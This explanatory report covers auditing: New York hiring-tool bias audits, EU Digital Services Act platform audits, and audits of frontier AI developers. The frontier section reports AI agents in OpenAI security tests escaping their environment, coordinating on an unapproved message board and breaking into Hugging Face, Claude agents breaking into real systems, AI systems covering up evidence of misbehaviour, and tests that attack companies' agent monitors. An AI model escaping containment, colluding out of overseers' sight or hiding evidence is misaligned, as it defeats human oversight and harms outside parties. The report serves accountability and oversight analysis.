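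**Trusted third parties.** An outside body can hold the group data so that the employer never sees it. For a hiring tool, this could work as follows:

1. Each applicant receives a random code and a link to the outside body's website, where she states her sex and race under that code.
2. The vendor sends the outside body a list of codes and outcomes, without names.
3. The outside body joins the two lists and returns only the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group.

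The employer then holds the names and the outside body holds the data on race, so neither has both. In 2020 Airbnb announced a related arrangement, in which an outside partner labels the race that a guest's name and photograph suggest so that Airbnb can look for discrimination in bookings.

The applicant now has to trust two organisations instead of one. If they combined their files, or a hacker obtained both, the codes would link each name to a race. Some applicants will also drop out when sent to an extra website, which widens the bounds again. The two organisations can reduce the risk of names being linked to race by deleting the codes as soon as they have joined the lists, but then nobody can recheck the audit from the original records.

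Small groups remain a problem under all three methods, because the published results can identify people. The city's "culture fit" example includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. If all four had scored below it, anyone who knew that one of them had applied would know that he had scored below the median. New York's rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish the group's size and rate. An employer can protect these applicants by pooling its data with other employers', but this hides its own ratio.

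## What an auditor's opinion is worth: the yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

In the yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, an auditor states whether a platform complied with each of several dozen duties and then gives an overall opinion. New York's hiring audits, by contrast, give ratios for readers to judge. The value of a Digital Services Act auditor's opinion depends mainly on the evidence the auditor gathered and whose definition of compliance they used.

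### Assurance and opinions

No audit can provide certainty, so accountants state how much assurance they offer. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that, for example, a platform answers complaints on time. To give limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that they found no sign of a problem. The Digital Services Act requires reasonable assurance, which its detailed audit rules describe as high but not absolute. Zornetta notes that auditors have seldom applied such a strict standard to anything as hard to measure as a company's conduct.

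Accountants have four main kinds of opinion:

- Positive, or "unqualified": the company meets the criteria in all important respects.
- Qualified: it meets them apart from a stated problem.
- Negative, or "adverse": it does not meet them.
- Disclaimer of opinion: the auditor could not get enough evidence to decide, so the company has neither passed nor failed.

For each duty under the Digital Services Act, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The overall opinion is the worst of these conclusions, so a single negative makes it negative. If a platform had 75 duties and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of a negative overall opinion would be 1 − 0.94⁷⁵, or 99%. A platform that fails one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails thirty, so readers have to look at the individual conclusions to tell them apart.

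### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines, which must also give researchers data, to commission and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers duties such as handling reports of illegal content, labelling advertisements and protecting minors, as well as any codes of conduct the platform has signed. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and test environments.

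If the opinion is not positive, the platform has one month to write an implementation report on what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but must explain why and propose another way to comply.

The auditor also examines the platform's yearly assessment of "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or minors. Article 34 requires this assessment, and another before the platform launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks it finds.

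Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms followed a sound procedure rather than whether they identified the right risks. EY, for example, inspected how YouTube scored the probability and severity of each risk, but apparently did not form its own view of the risks. In at least three other audits, the auditors recommended clearer rules on when to assess a new feature, according to Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* None of these auditors said that the platform should have assessed a particular feature before launching it.

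### Five ways to gather evidence

Most of the auditors follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than financial accounts. Solarova and colleagues list five techniques that the standard takes from financial auditing. The table shows how each applies to a fairly stable process and to a feed.

| Technique | Does the platform answer complaints within 72 hours? | Does switching off profiling change the feed? |
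|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the policy and the times on a sample of complaints | Read the code and settings behind the switch |
| Observation | Watch staff handle complaints | Watch an engineer use the switch on one account |
| Inquiry | Ask managers what happens when staff fall behind | Ask engineers what the switch does |
| Confirmation | Ask complainants when they got an answer | Few outsiders know how the feed ranks posts |
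| Re-performance | Recalculate the answer times from the log | Rerun the ranking, if the platform kept that version |

These techniques work well for complaints because each complaint leaves a dated record. Suppose the auditor draws 60 complaints at random from the whole year and finds that the platform answered all of them on time. If 5% of all answers had been late, the chance of drawing a sample with no late answers would have been about 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰). She can therefore be fairly confident that the platform answered at least 95% on time.

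An afternoon's test of the feed is only weak evidence of how it behaves over a year. If the platform retrains its ranking model weekly, the test covers one of about 52 versions that year. The feed also keeps adapting to its users' behavior, so a setting that visibly changes the recommendations today may have little effect after another week of scrolling.

### Four reports on the same duties

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors tested three duties in the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok.

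| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed ranks posts | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence on all the changes made during the year |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Stated that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, which left TikTok's age checks unexamined |
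| Do not target ads using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could choose only from an approved list | Noted that a contract made the data controller responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested whether the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords |

The ban on profiled ads applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Meta's auditor defined reasonable certainty as the user's stated age. A fourteen-year-old who claims to be twenty would therefore count as an adult, and the audit would not reveal how many such users there are. Meta shows no ads at all to users it identifies as minors, so the rule is easy to check for them, but not for minors who claim to be adults.

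TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not establish something, while EY reached positive conclusions on equally difficult questions. TikTok may have been penalised for KPMG's candour, or it may have kept worse records than YouTube, in which case a harsher conclusion was fair. With only one TikTok report, readers can't separate the auditor's strictness from the platform's conduct. EY's tests of YouTube and Facebook are clearer evidence of inconsistency, because the same firm tested the same duty in two ways.

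Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that they read only the public versions of the reports. Confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests, and the public text covers only what auditors reported doing. The researchers did not interview any auditors, and auditors may have improved their methods since the first round. The researchers also develop the simulated-user tests they recommend as a remedy, so they have some interest in finding shortcomings in other methods.

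### Duties the auditors did not judge

The act leaves words such as "timely" undefined. In its Facebook audit, EY used the text of the law and any definitions Meta had supplied. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, according to Holznagel. Meta defined a "timely" answer to a complaint as one within 72 hours. It considered users to be "frequently" posting clearly illegal content once they reached seven violations in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours.

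Publishing these definitions is useful, because outsiders can now dispute them. But an auditor who accepts them is checking whether Meta follows its own rules. Campaigners had complained that the non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram did not stay selected. EY did not raise this in its audits, perhaps because it had never defined what an effective choice of feed would require.

Auditors were also reluctant to vouch for algorithms. In the YouTube report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems. KPMG made a similar statement about TikTok, and so did Deloitte about LinkedIn. EY did check that the main ranking factors in YouTube's documents and code matched its public description. This check is useful, but it doesn't show whether the feed recommends harmful videos.

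The auditors did not assess some of the platforms' duties. EY did not audit Facebook on 14 provisions that the European Commission was investigating, and KPMG left out six for TikTok. Guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which the big audit firms belong, advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no such exemption. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

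Some audits give no opinion on the duties where a second view would be most useful to readers. In the first round, AliExpress's auditor gave no opinion on the main risk-management duties. The European Commission has since fined the company €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

### Results of the first two rounds

By Albert's count, EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. The most complete comparison of results is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). As an auditor, KPMG has an interest in showing that the audits work, but it compiled the figures from public reports that others can check.

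| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines with a report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions hardly changed because one failed duty is enough to make them negative. Negative conclusions on individual duties almost halved, but not all of this decline reflects better conduct. The three shares add up to 100%, so they leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If one auditor finds a failure and the next declines to judge that duty, the negative conclusion disappears from the figures even if the platform has changed nothing. The second round also included four new platforms, one of which, the pornography site Stripchat, received the only fully positive opinion.

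The share of negative conclusions on duties covering recommendation systems fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% depending on the duty. But it rose from 15% to 43% for the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they reported and how to appeal.

Wikipedia's results changed the most. It was the only platform without a negative conclusion in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second, even though the auditor was the same. Part of this change may come from how KPMG counted the conclusions. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article, so one failure could count several times.

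KPMG also concludes that platforms' risk assessments have matured, but in the second round only 32% of platforms received a positive conclusion without comments on identifying their risks, and 30% on reducing them. Others who read the assessments themselves are less impressed. The campaign groups EPD and Liberties report in EPD's *The Digital Services Act* that the second set did not meaningfully improve on the first in how platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate. In *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026), ECNL finds five major gaps and doubts that the assessments provide meaningful accountability. These views fit with KPMG's figures, because a platform can document its procedure better and still write little of substance about the risks.

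### X changes its auditor

FTI, which audited X while the Commission was investigating the company, was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on risk management. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never produced it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but limiting their reach, which it treated purely as a safeguard, although leaving the posts up could create risks.

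X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on risk management, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 75 duties:

- BDO did not test ten duties because the Commission was investigating them. They included the two on which FTI had reached negative conclusions about risk management.
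- For 14 others, X reported no occurrences during the ten-month audit period, so BDO examined only the design of its procedures. These included the duty to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content.
- The remaining 51 were positive or positive with comments.

BDO still gave a "Negative" overall opinion, which it also called "Qualified", and explained that it lacked the evidence to form a conclusion. In ordinary accounting terms, this is closest to a disclaimer. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion in similar circumstances. FTI had found failures at X, while BDO had left duties untested, but someone who read only the overall opinions would think that X had failed twice for similar reasons.

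Nobody outside X knows why it changed auditors. The law allows the change, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. Albert argues that X could expect BDO to withhold its opinion on the disputed duties. Whatever X intended, the change shows that a platform can replace a critical auditor and that its next report can then omit the earlier failures. A rule requiring each new auditor to state what happened to earlier negative findings would make this harder.

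Even the stricter auditor, FTI, missed X's restrictions on researchers' access to public data. According to Zornetta, FTI concluded that X was giving proper access, although the Commission had already issued preliminary charges to the contrary. The Commission later fined X partly for those restrictions.

### The third round

Platforms began publishing their third-round reports in late November 2026, and some had not appeared by 1 December. No tally of the auditors' opinions is available yet. The clearest conflict between a platform and its auditor in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) concerns Pornhub. The company again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that doing so would push people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting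 minors for the second year in a row. An auditor can therefore reach a firm conclusion on a disputed duty, and the platform may still not act on it.

Auditors now have a better benchmark for this duty. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a user's own statement of age is no longer sufficient, and most platforms now compare their child-protection measures with these guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but an auditor who accepted stated ages today would need a stronger justification than EY did in 2024.

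The audits will also cover more services. The Commission added Roblox and Reddit to the list at the same time as ChatGPT, as Peers records. Their first audit reports may be some time away, since the shopping platform Temu joined the list in May 2024 and had not published one by December 2025.

### Simulated users run by auditors

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also test platforms with simulated users, the sock-puppet method that outside researchers already use. To check the ban on profiled ads for minors, an auditor could proceed as follows:

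1. Create two sets of accounts, one with ages from 14 to 17 and one from 18 to 25. Give both the same mix of interests, genders and EU countries.
2. Have each account search for and watch videos on its assigned interest, such as gaming or fitness.
3. Run the accounts for 20 days, for up to an hour a day, and record the ads.
4. Compare how many ads in each set match the account's interest.

Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform is profiling minors if the minors do not see significantly fewer ads matching their interests than the adults do. This rule needs changing before anyone uses it in an audit, because a small test can easily miss a real difference and lead the auditor to fault a platform that obeys the law. Suppose 30% of the adults' ads match their interests and 20% of the minors' do. To detect this difference with 80% power, the auditor needs about 290 independent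 ads per group. If each account sees 60 ads and their correlation within an account is 0.1, the auditor needs about 34 accounts per group.

A match doesn't prove profiling either. A platform may show a gaming ad beside a gaming video without using anything it knows about the viewer. The auditor could open the same videos from accounts with no history and check whether the minors' accounts see more matching ads than those accounts do.

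Testing platforms with simulated users also has practical difficulties. Auditors need separate software for each platform and a new script for each question, and the scripts behave more simply than people do. Researchers often can't replicate earlier tests after a platform changes. Auditors also can't use simulated users to check whether staff handle complaints properly or whether managers act on known risks, so Solarova and colleagues recommend the method as an addition to ordinary audits, not a replacement.

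Auditors would have an advantage over outsiders, because the platform has to cooperate with them. The audit rules already require auditors to run tests, including tests of algorithms, when they have reasonable doubts about compliance. Holznagel argues that research, press reports and whistleblowers have given auditors ample reason to doubt that recommendation systems comply.

### The controls and records that audits demand

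Defenders of the yearly audits point to the controls that companies have to build to pass. A control is a routine check that prevents or catches a failure, such as an alert when a complaint has waited 60 hours. If controls work reliably, the auditor can test them instead of examining many individual cases. KPMG reports that many platforms did not have good enough controls for this. Zalando often had controls, but its auditor never considered them sufficient to support a conclusion.

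*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's own magazine, Compact, reports "measurable improvements in compliance" between the first two rounds of audits. More platforms offer a feed without profiling, and negative conclusions on public advertising archives fell from roughly 63% to 19%. The audits probably contributed, since they identified specific gaps and auditors came back a year later. But the Commission was also investigating platforms and threatening fines, and there is no comparable group of platforms without audits, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement the audits caused.

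The case for better records is stronger, because the audits show directly where evidence is missing. KPMG could not conclude that TikTok's feed settings had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the recommendation system. Engineers can supply that evidence by keeping a change history and automatically testing the user settings before and after each change. They should run the tests on accounts that stay in use for several days, and store the results with the version label. The next auditor could then pick random dates from the whole year and check whether the settings worked on each one.

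## Audits of the companies that build the most capable AI

The European audits examine services that the public already uses. The most capable AI models can do damage earlier, while only the company that built them has access to them. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's own security tests escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company used only internally. An audit limited to the products OpenAI sold would not have covered that model.

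### Why auditors look at the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover a frontier developer's digital systems, computing hardware and decision-making. They list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to a chatbot. The auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

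The July incident shows why internal use belongs on the list. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards during the tests to measure what the models could really do. In its technical report, OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, an auditor of those products could have correctly concluded that the guardrails worked, but would have learned nothing about the part of the company where they were off.

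Internal security needs its own tests. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists two in its *Updates*. In March 2026 a METR employee published the results of a three-week test that attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another non-profit, published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI. Both tests found previously unknown weaknesses.

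Decisions about safety are harder to test. If a company promises to delay a model that exceeds a danger threshold, the auditor has to see the measurement, find out who received it, and check what the company did next. She can't learn any of this from the model.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an early attempt to examine several companies in this way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission.

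### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence a reader can place in them. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from audits in which the auditor takes much of what the company tells her on trust to audits in which she can rule out deception on any important point.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access and time | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
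| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company supplies | Limited access for a fixed period, mainly to judge a particular system | Yes, as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less, because she examines more of the evidence directly | More non-public information and more time, to judge risks across the company | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Few of the company's statements | Continuing access to systems, records and staff | Not yet |
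| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company deceive her in an important way | Continuing access, plus proof that the records are genuine and complete | Not yet |

If a company claims that it monitors every AI agent its engineers use, an auditor working at AAL-1 might read the policy, look at the company's test results and try the monitor on one system. At AAL-2, she would pick agent sessions from the logs herself and ask staff whether any team works outside the monitor. With continuing access, she could notice that a team had switched the monitor off for a week in March. To reach AAL-4, she would also have to establish that the company wasn't keeping a second set of agents out of the logs.

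The last task shows why the top levels are out of reach for now. If a company has 100,000 AI chips and its records account for 99% of their use, the missing 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips running all month, or about 720,000 chip-hours. That is easily enough to retrain an existing model for a purpose the auditor never hears about. The auditor would need tamper-proof records of nearly all the computing, and proof of which model ran. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can provide some of this for small models, but they are still too slow or too limited for the largest ones.

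Audits also face organisational obstacles. Few people have the necessary expertise in AI, security and corporate governance, and companies have little practice in opening all their records to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues recommend a research programme and early trials with the leading developers.

### Three investigations compared

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level in current practice. Three investigations published between August and November show how much outsiders have since been able to see. METR first examined the Hugging Face incident. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) then assessed part of Anthropic's case that its models were safe. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated how much AI was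 speeding up Anthropic's own research.

| | Hugging Face incident (August) | Anthropic's risk report (October) | Research acceleration (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions agreed in advance | One section of the report | How fast Anthropic's models are improving, and how much of that is due to AI |
| Access | On site at OpenAI, but no queries to the main model involved | The internal version of the report, and nothing else | Internal data, the private risk report and about 15 staff interviews |
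| Time | Three researchers, six days | "Relatively lightweight", by its own description | About two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks |
| Company's power over publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

Three people working for six days do at most 18 days of work, far less than the roughly 140 days that two and a half people do in eleven weeks.

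### What the investigators found at OpenAI

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to work separately. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts their number at roughly 700. According to OpenAI's technical report, they had begun passing messages to each other in May through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. In early July they compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They then used another, previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face.

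METR's team was two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on the same day and linked to METR's. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to models trying to solve the tests they had been set, and promised tighter network controls, more monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a stronger process for handling incidents.

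The investigation gave outsiders a second account of an event they could not have examined themselves. But as Goyal and colleagues point out, it was the only external investigation, and its terms were narrow. The researchers could not query the main model, so they had to work from records of what it had already done and could not test whether it would behave the same way in a similar situation.

One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, later defended the report in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that readers could judge the evidence for themselves. She concedes that the team published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

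### The October review: the right conclusion, for weaker reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

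Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or training justified the same confidence, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Some examples in the internal version, which Anthropic had left out of the public one, made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

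When an audit finds a model safe, the reason matters more than the finding itself. If the model is safe because its safeguards work, a more capable successor with the same safeguards may be safe too, but if it just isn't capable enough to cause harm, the finding may not hold for the next release.

Anthropic had the right to block the review but made no redactions. After hearing the company's comments, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but changed none of their conclusions. Criticism had been published under this process before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, so readers could see what the reviewers had thought before the company responded.

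### The November assessment and its missing evidence

The November assessment examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, compared with their pace from March 2024 to October 2025. This matters for safety because a company whose AI speeds up its research may have less time to find problems before the next, more capable model arrives.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR compared the growth of an index that combines benchmark scores before and after October 2025. Growth since then was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. After considering the rest of the evidence, METR estimated that improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

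When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can't check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate concern, particularly for anyone who wants AI research to slow down, but the redactions also protect the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

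METR limited the damage by securing the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know where the gaps are, which was not true of New York's missing hiring audits. METR was also free to publish its highest-level conclusions.

The private material also let METR check Anthropic's public claims. In August, the company's public report said that AI had sped up its research substantially but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one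 leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence was arithmetically defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the measure's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't establish whether the true value is above or below 2. The difference particularly mattered to readers because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for automated research. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current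 models.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its live systems. She stays longer than an investigator who visits for six days and is shown records that staff have gathered. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) uses the term mainly for work on site, though it explains that an evaluator could also work remotely, with the access of a remote employee. It credits METR with the first pilot, in March 2026.

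Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the idea in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that such teams report incidents, check whether companies keep their safety commitments, and examine how models are trained and how the finished models behave. He compared the teams to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team on 15 October. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. The terms were better than those METR had agreed earlier for the October review. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can no longer veto the team's conclusions. It can still require redactions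 of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

When outsiders ask a company for complete records, the company can find incidents it had overlooked, as Anthropic did in 2026. In July, it disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, after a configuration error connected it to the internet. Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this incident.

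Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further incident of similar severity. If the six embedded evaluators each read one of those transcripts a minute, they would need about 13 years of full-time work to finish. They have to rely on software, but they should be wary of relying only on Claude to judge transcripts of Anthropic's models.

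Engineers need to keep a list of every place where the company runs its models, including tests, training and tools that only staff use, and record which ones can reach the internet. Logs from all of them should go to a store that the models can't alter. An evaluator can then draw her own sample instead of accepting one that staff have chosen. METR recommended in October that companies treat such monitoring tools as critical to security, because AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

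In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

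METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. The published findings also count against the charge that METR is too friendly. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, criticised the wording of the company's public report and disclosed the extent of the redactions. Social ties may still affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and readers cannot detect that from a finished report.

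The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whose powers come from the law. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) criticizes the whole practice on the same grounds, since it still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be careful about what she publishes, even if the company never threatens her.

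Giving outside evaluators access also creates a security risk for companies. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models, and other attackers later probed its systems. METR believes none of them reached sensitive information. An evaluator with the same access as a company's employees would be a more attractive target.

Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as a spectrum, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many auditors with less access and more independence. Companies can combine the two. Embedded evaluators can look for problems that outsiders would miss, and auditors with no continuing relationship with the company can check a sample of the evaluators' work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, adds that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A second team could also rerun repeatable tests to check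 the embedded evaluators' work.

### What the law requires

Two of the three main state laws on frontier AI require companies to publish and report, but not to have an independent audit.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From the start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
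| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Similar reporting duty |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The duties in New York's law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and a first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. California also protects whistleblowers.

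The definition of an incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger the reporting duty in California's SB 53. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents had injured nobody, and they escaped during an evaluation. OpenAI published an account and let investigators in, but SB 53 did not require either.

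Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the statute, under which companies will have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met the duties in the same section. An auditor could therefore conclude that a company had met all of those duties without judging whether its models were safe, much as some European auditors checked only platforms' procedures for assessing risks.

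The Illinois requirement answers part of Gyges's objection. A company subject to it can dismiss a particular auditor, but from 2028 it must have an auditor.

Some bills in Congress would require frontier developers to undergo audits, but these proposals are not yet law. OpenAI supports one of them, the FRONTIER Act. Support from a company that the rules would cover makes a law easier to pass, but it is little evidence of how demanding the audits would be. That depends on what the auditor may see and publish, and whether the company can refuse. Meanwhile, companies can volunteer for audits. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

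### Cost, immature methods and false confidence

Cost is the weakest objection to these audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit relying mainly on direct evidence costs $1 million or more. For a company just above New York's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Even $5 million a year for continuing access would be 1%, and the leading developers earn far more than the threshold. Requiring the same audits of every developer would burden small ones more, which is a good reason for the threshold.

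Audits of frontier models are limited more by a shortage of experts than by a shortage of money. AI companies often want to hire the same people who are able to examine a frontier model's training, and every audit takes up the time of the company's own engineers. If several states required separate audits with different criteria, engineers would spend much of that time answering the same questions again. Legislators could avoid this by accepting one audit for several laws, as California already does with privacy assessments.

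Cotra, who works in the field at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' safety claims are also too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, so a formal verdict would suggest more precision than the science allows.

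Cotra argues that outside investigators should work more like scientists, looking for evidence on the major questions and publishing as much of it as possible. Competing companies could then learn from each other's safety work, which they seldom share privately, and outside scientists could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, who couldn't easily hide lenient or careless judgements if they had to show their evidence.

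This argument is persuasive for the risk of losing control of AI, but it applies less to some other parts of a company audit. An auditor can already test whether an unauthorised employee can copy a model's weights, whether logs cover every internal agent, and whether managers followed their published procedure. These tests don't require a theory of an AI system's goals. Auditors of frontier companies could reach firm conclusions on such points and report the rest as open research, with the evidence.

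The November assessment fell well short of Cotra's own standard because Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence from readers. METR could hardly have avoided this without giving up the access that produced the findings. A regulator or a second evaluator with permission to see the redacted material could check the reasoning without publishing anything. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

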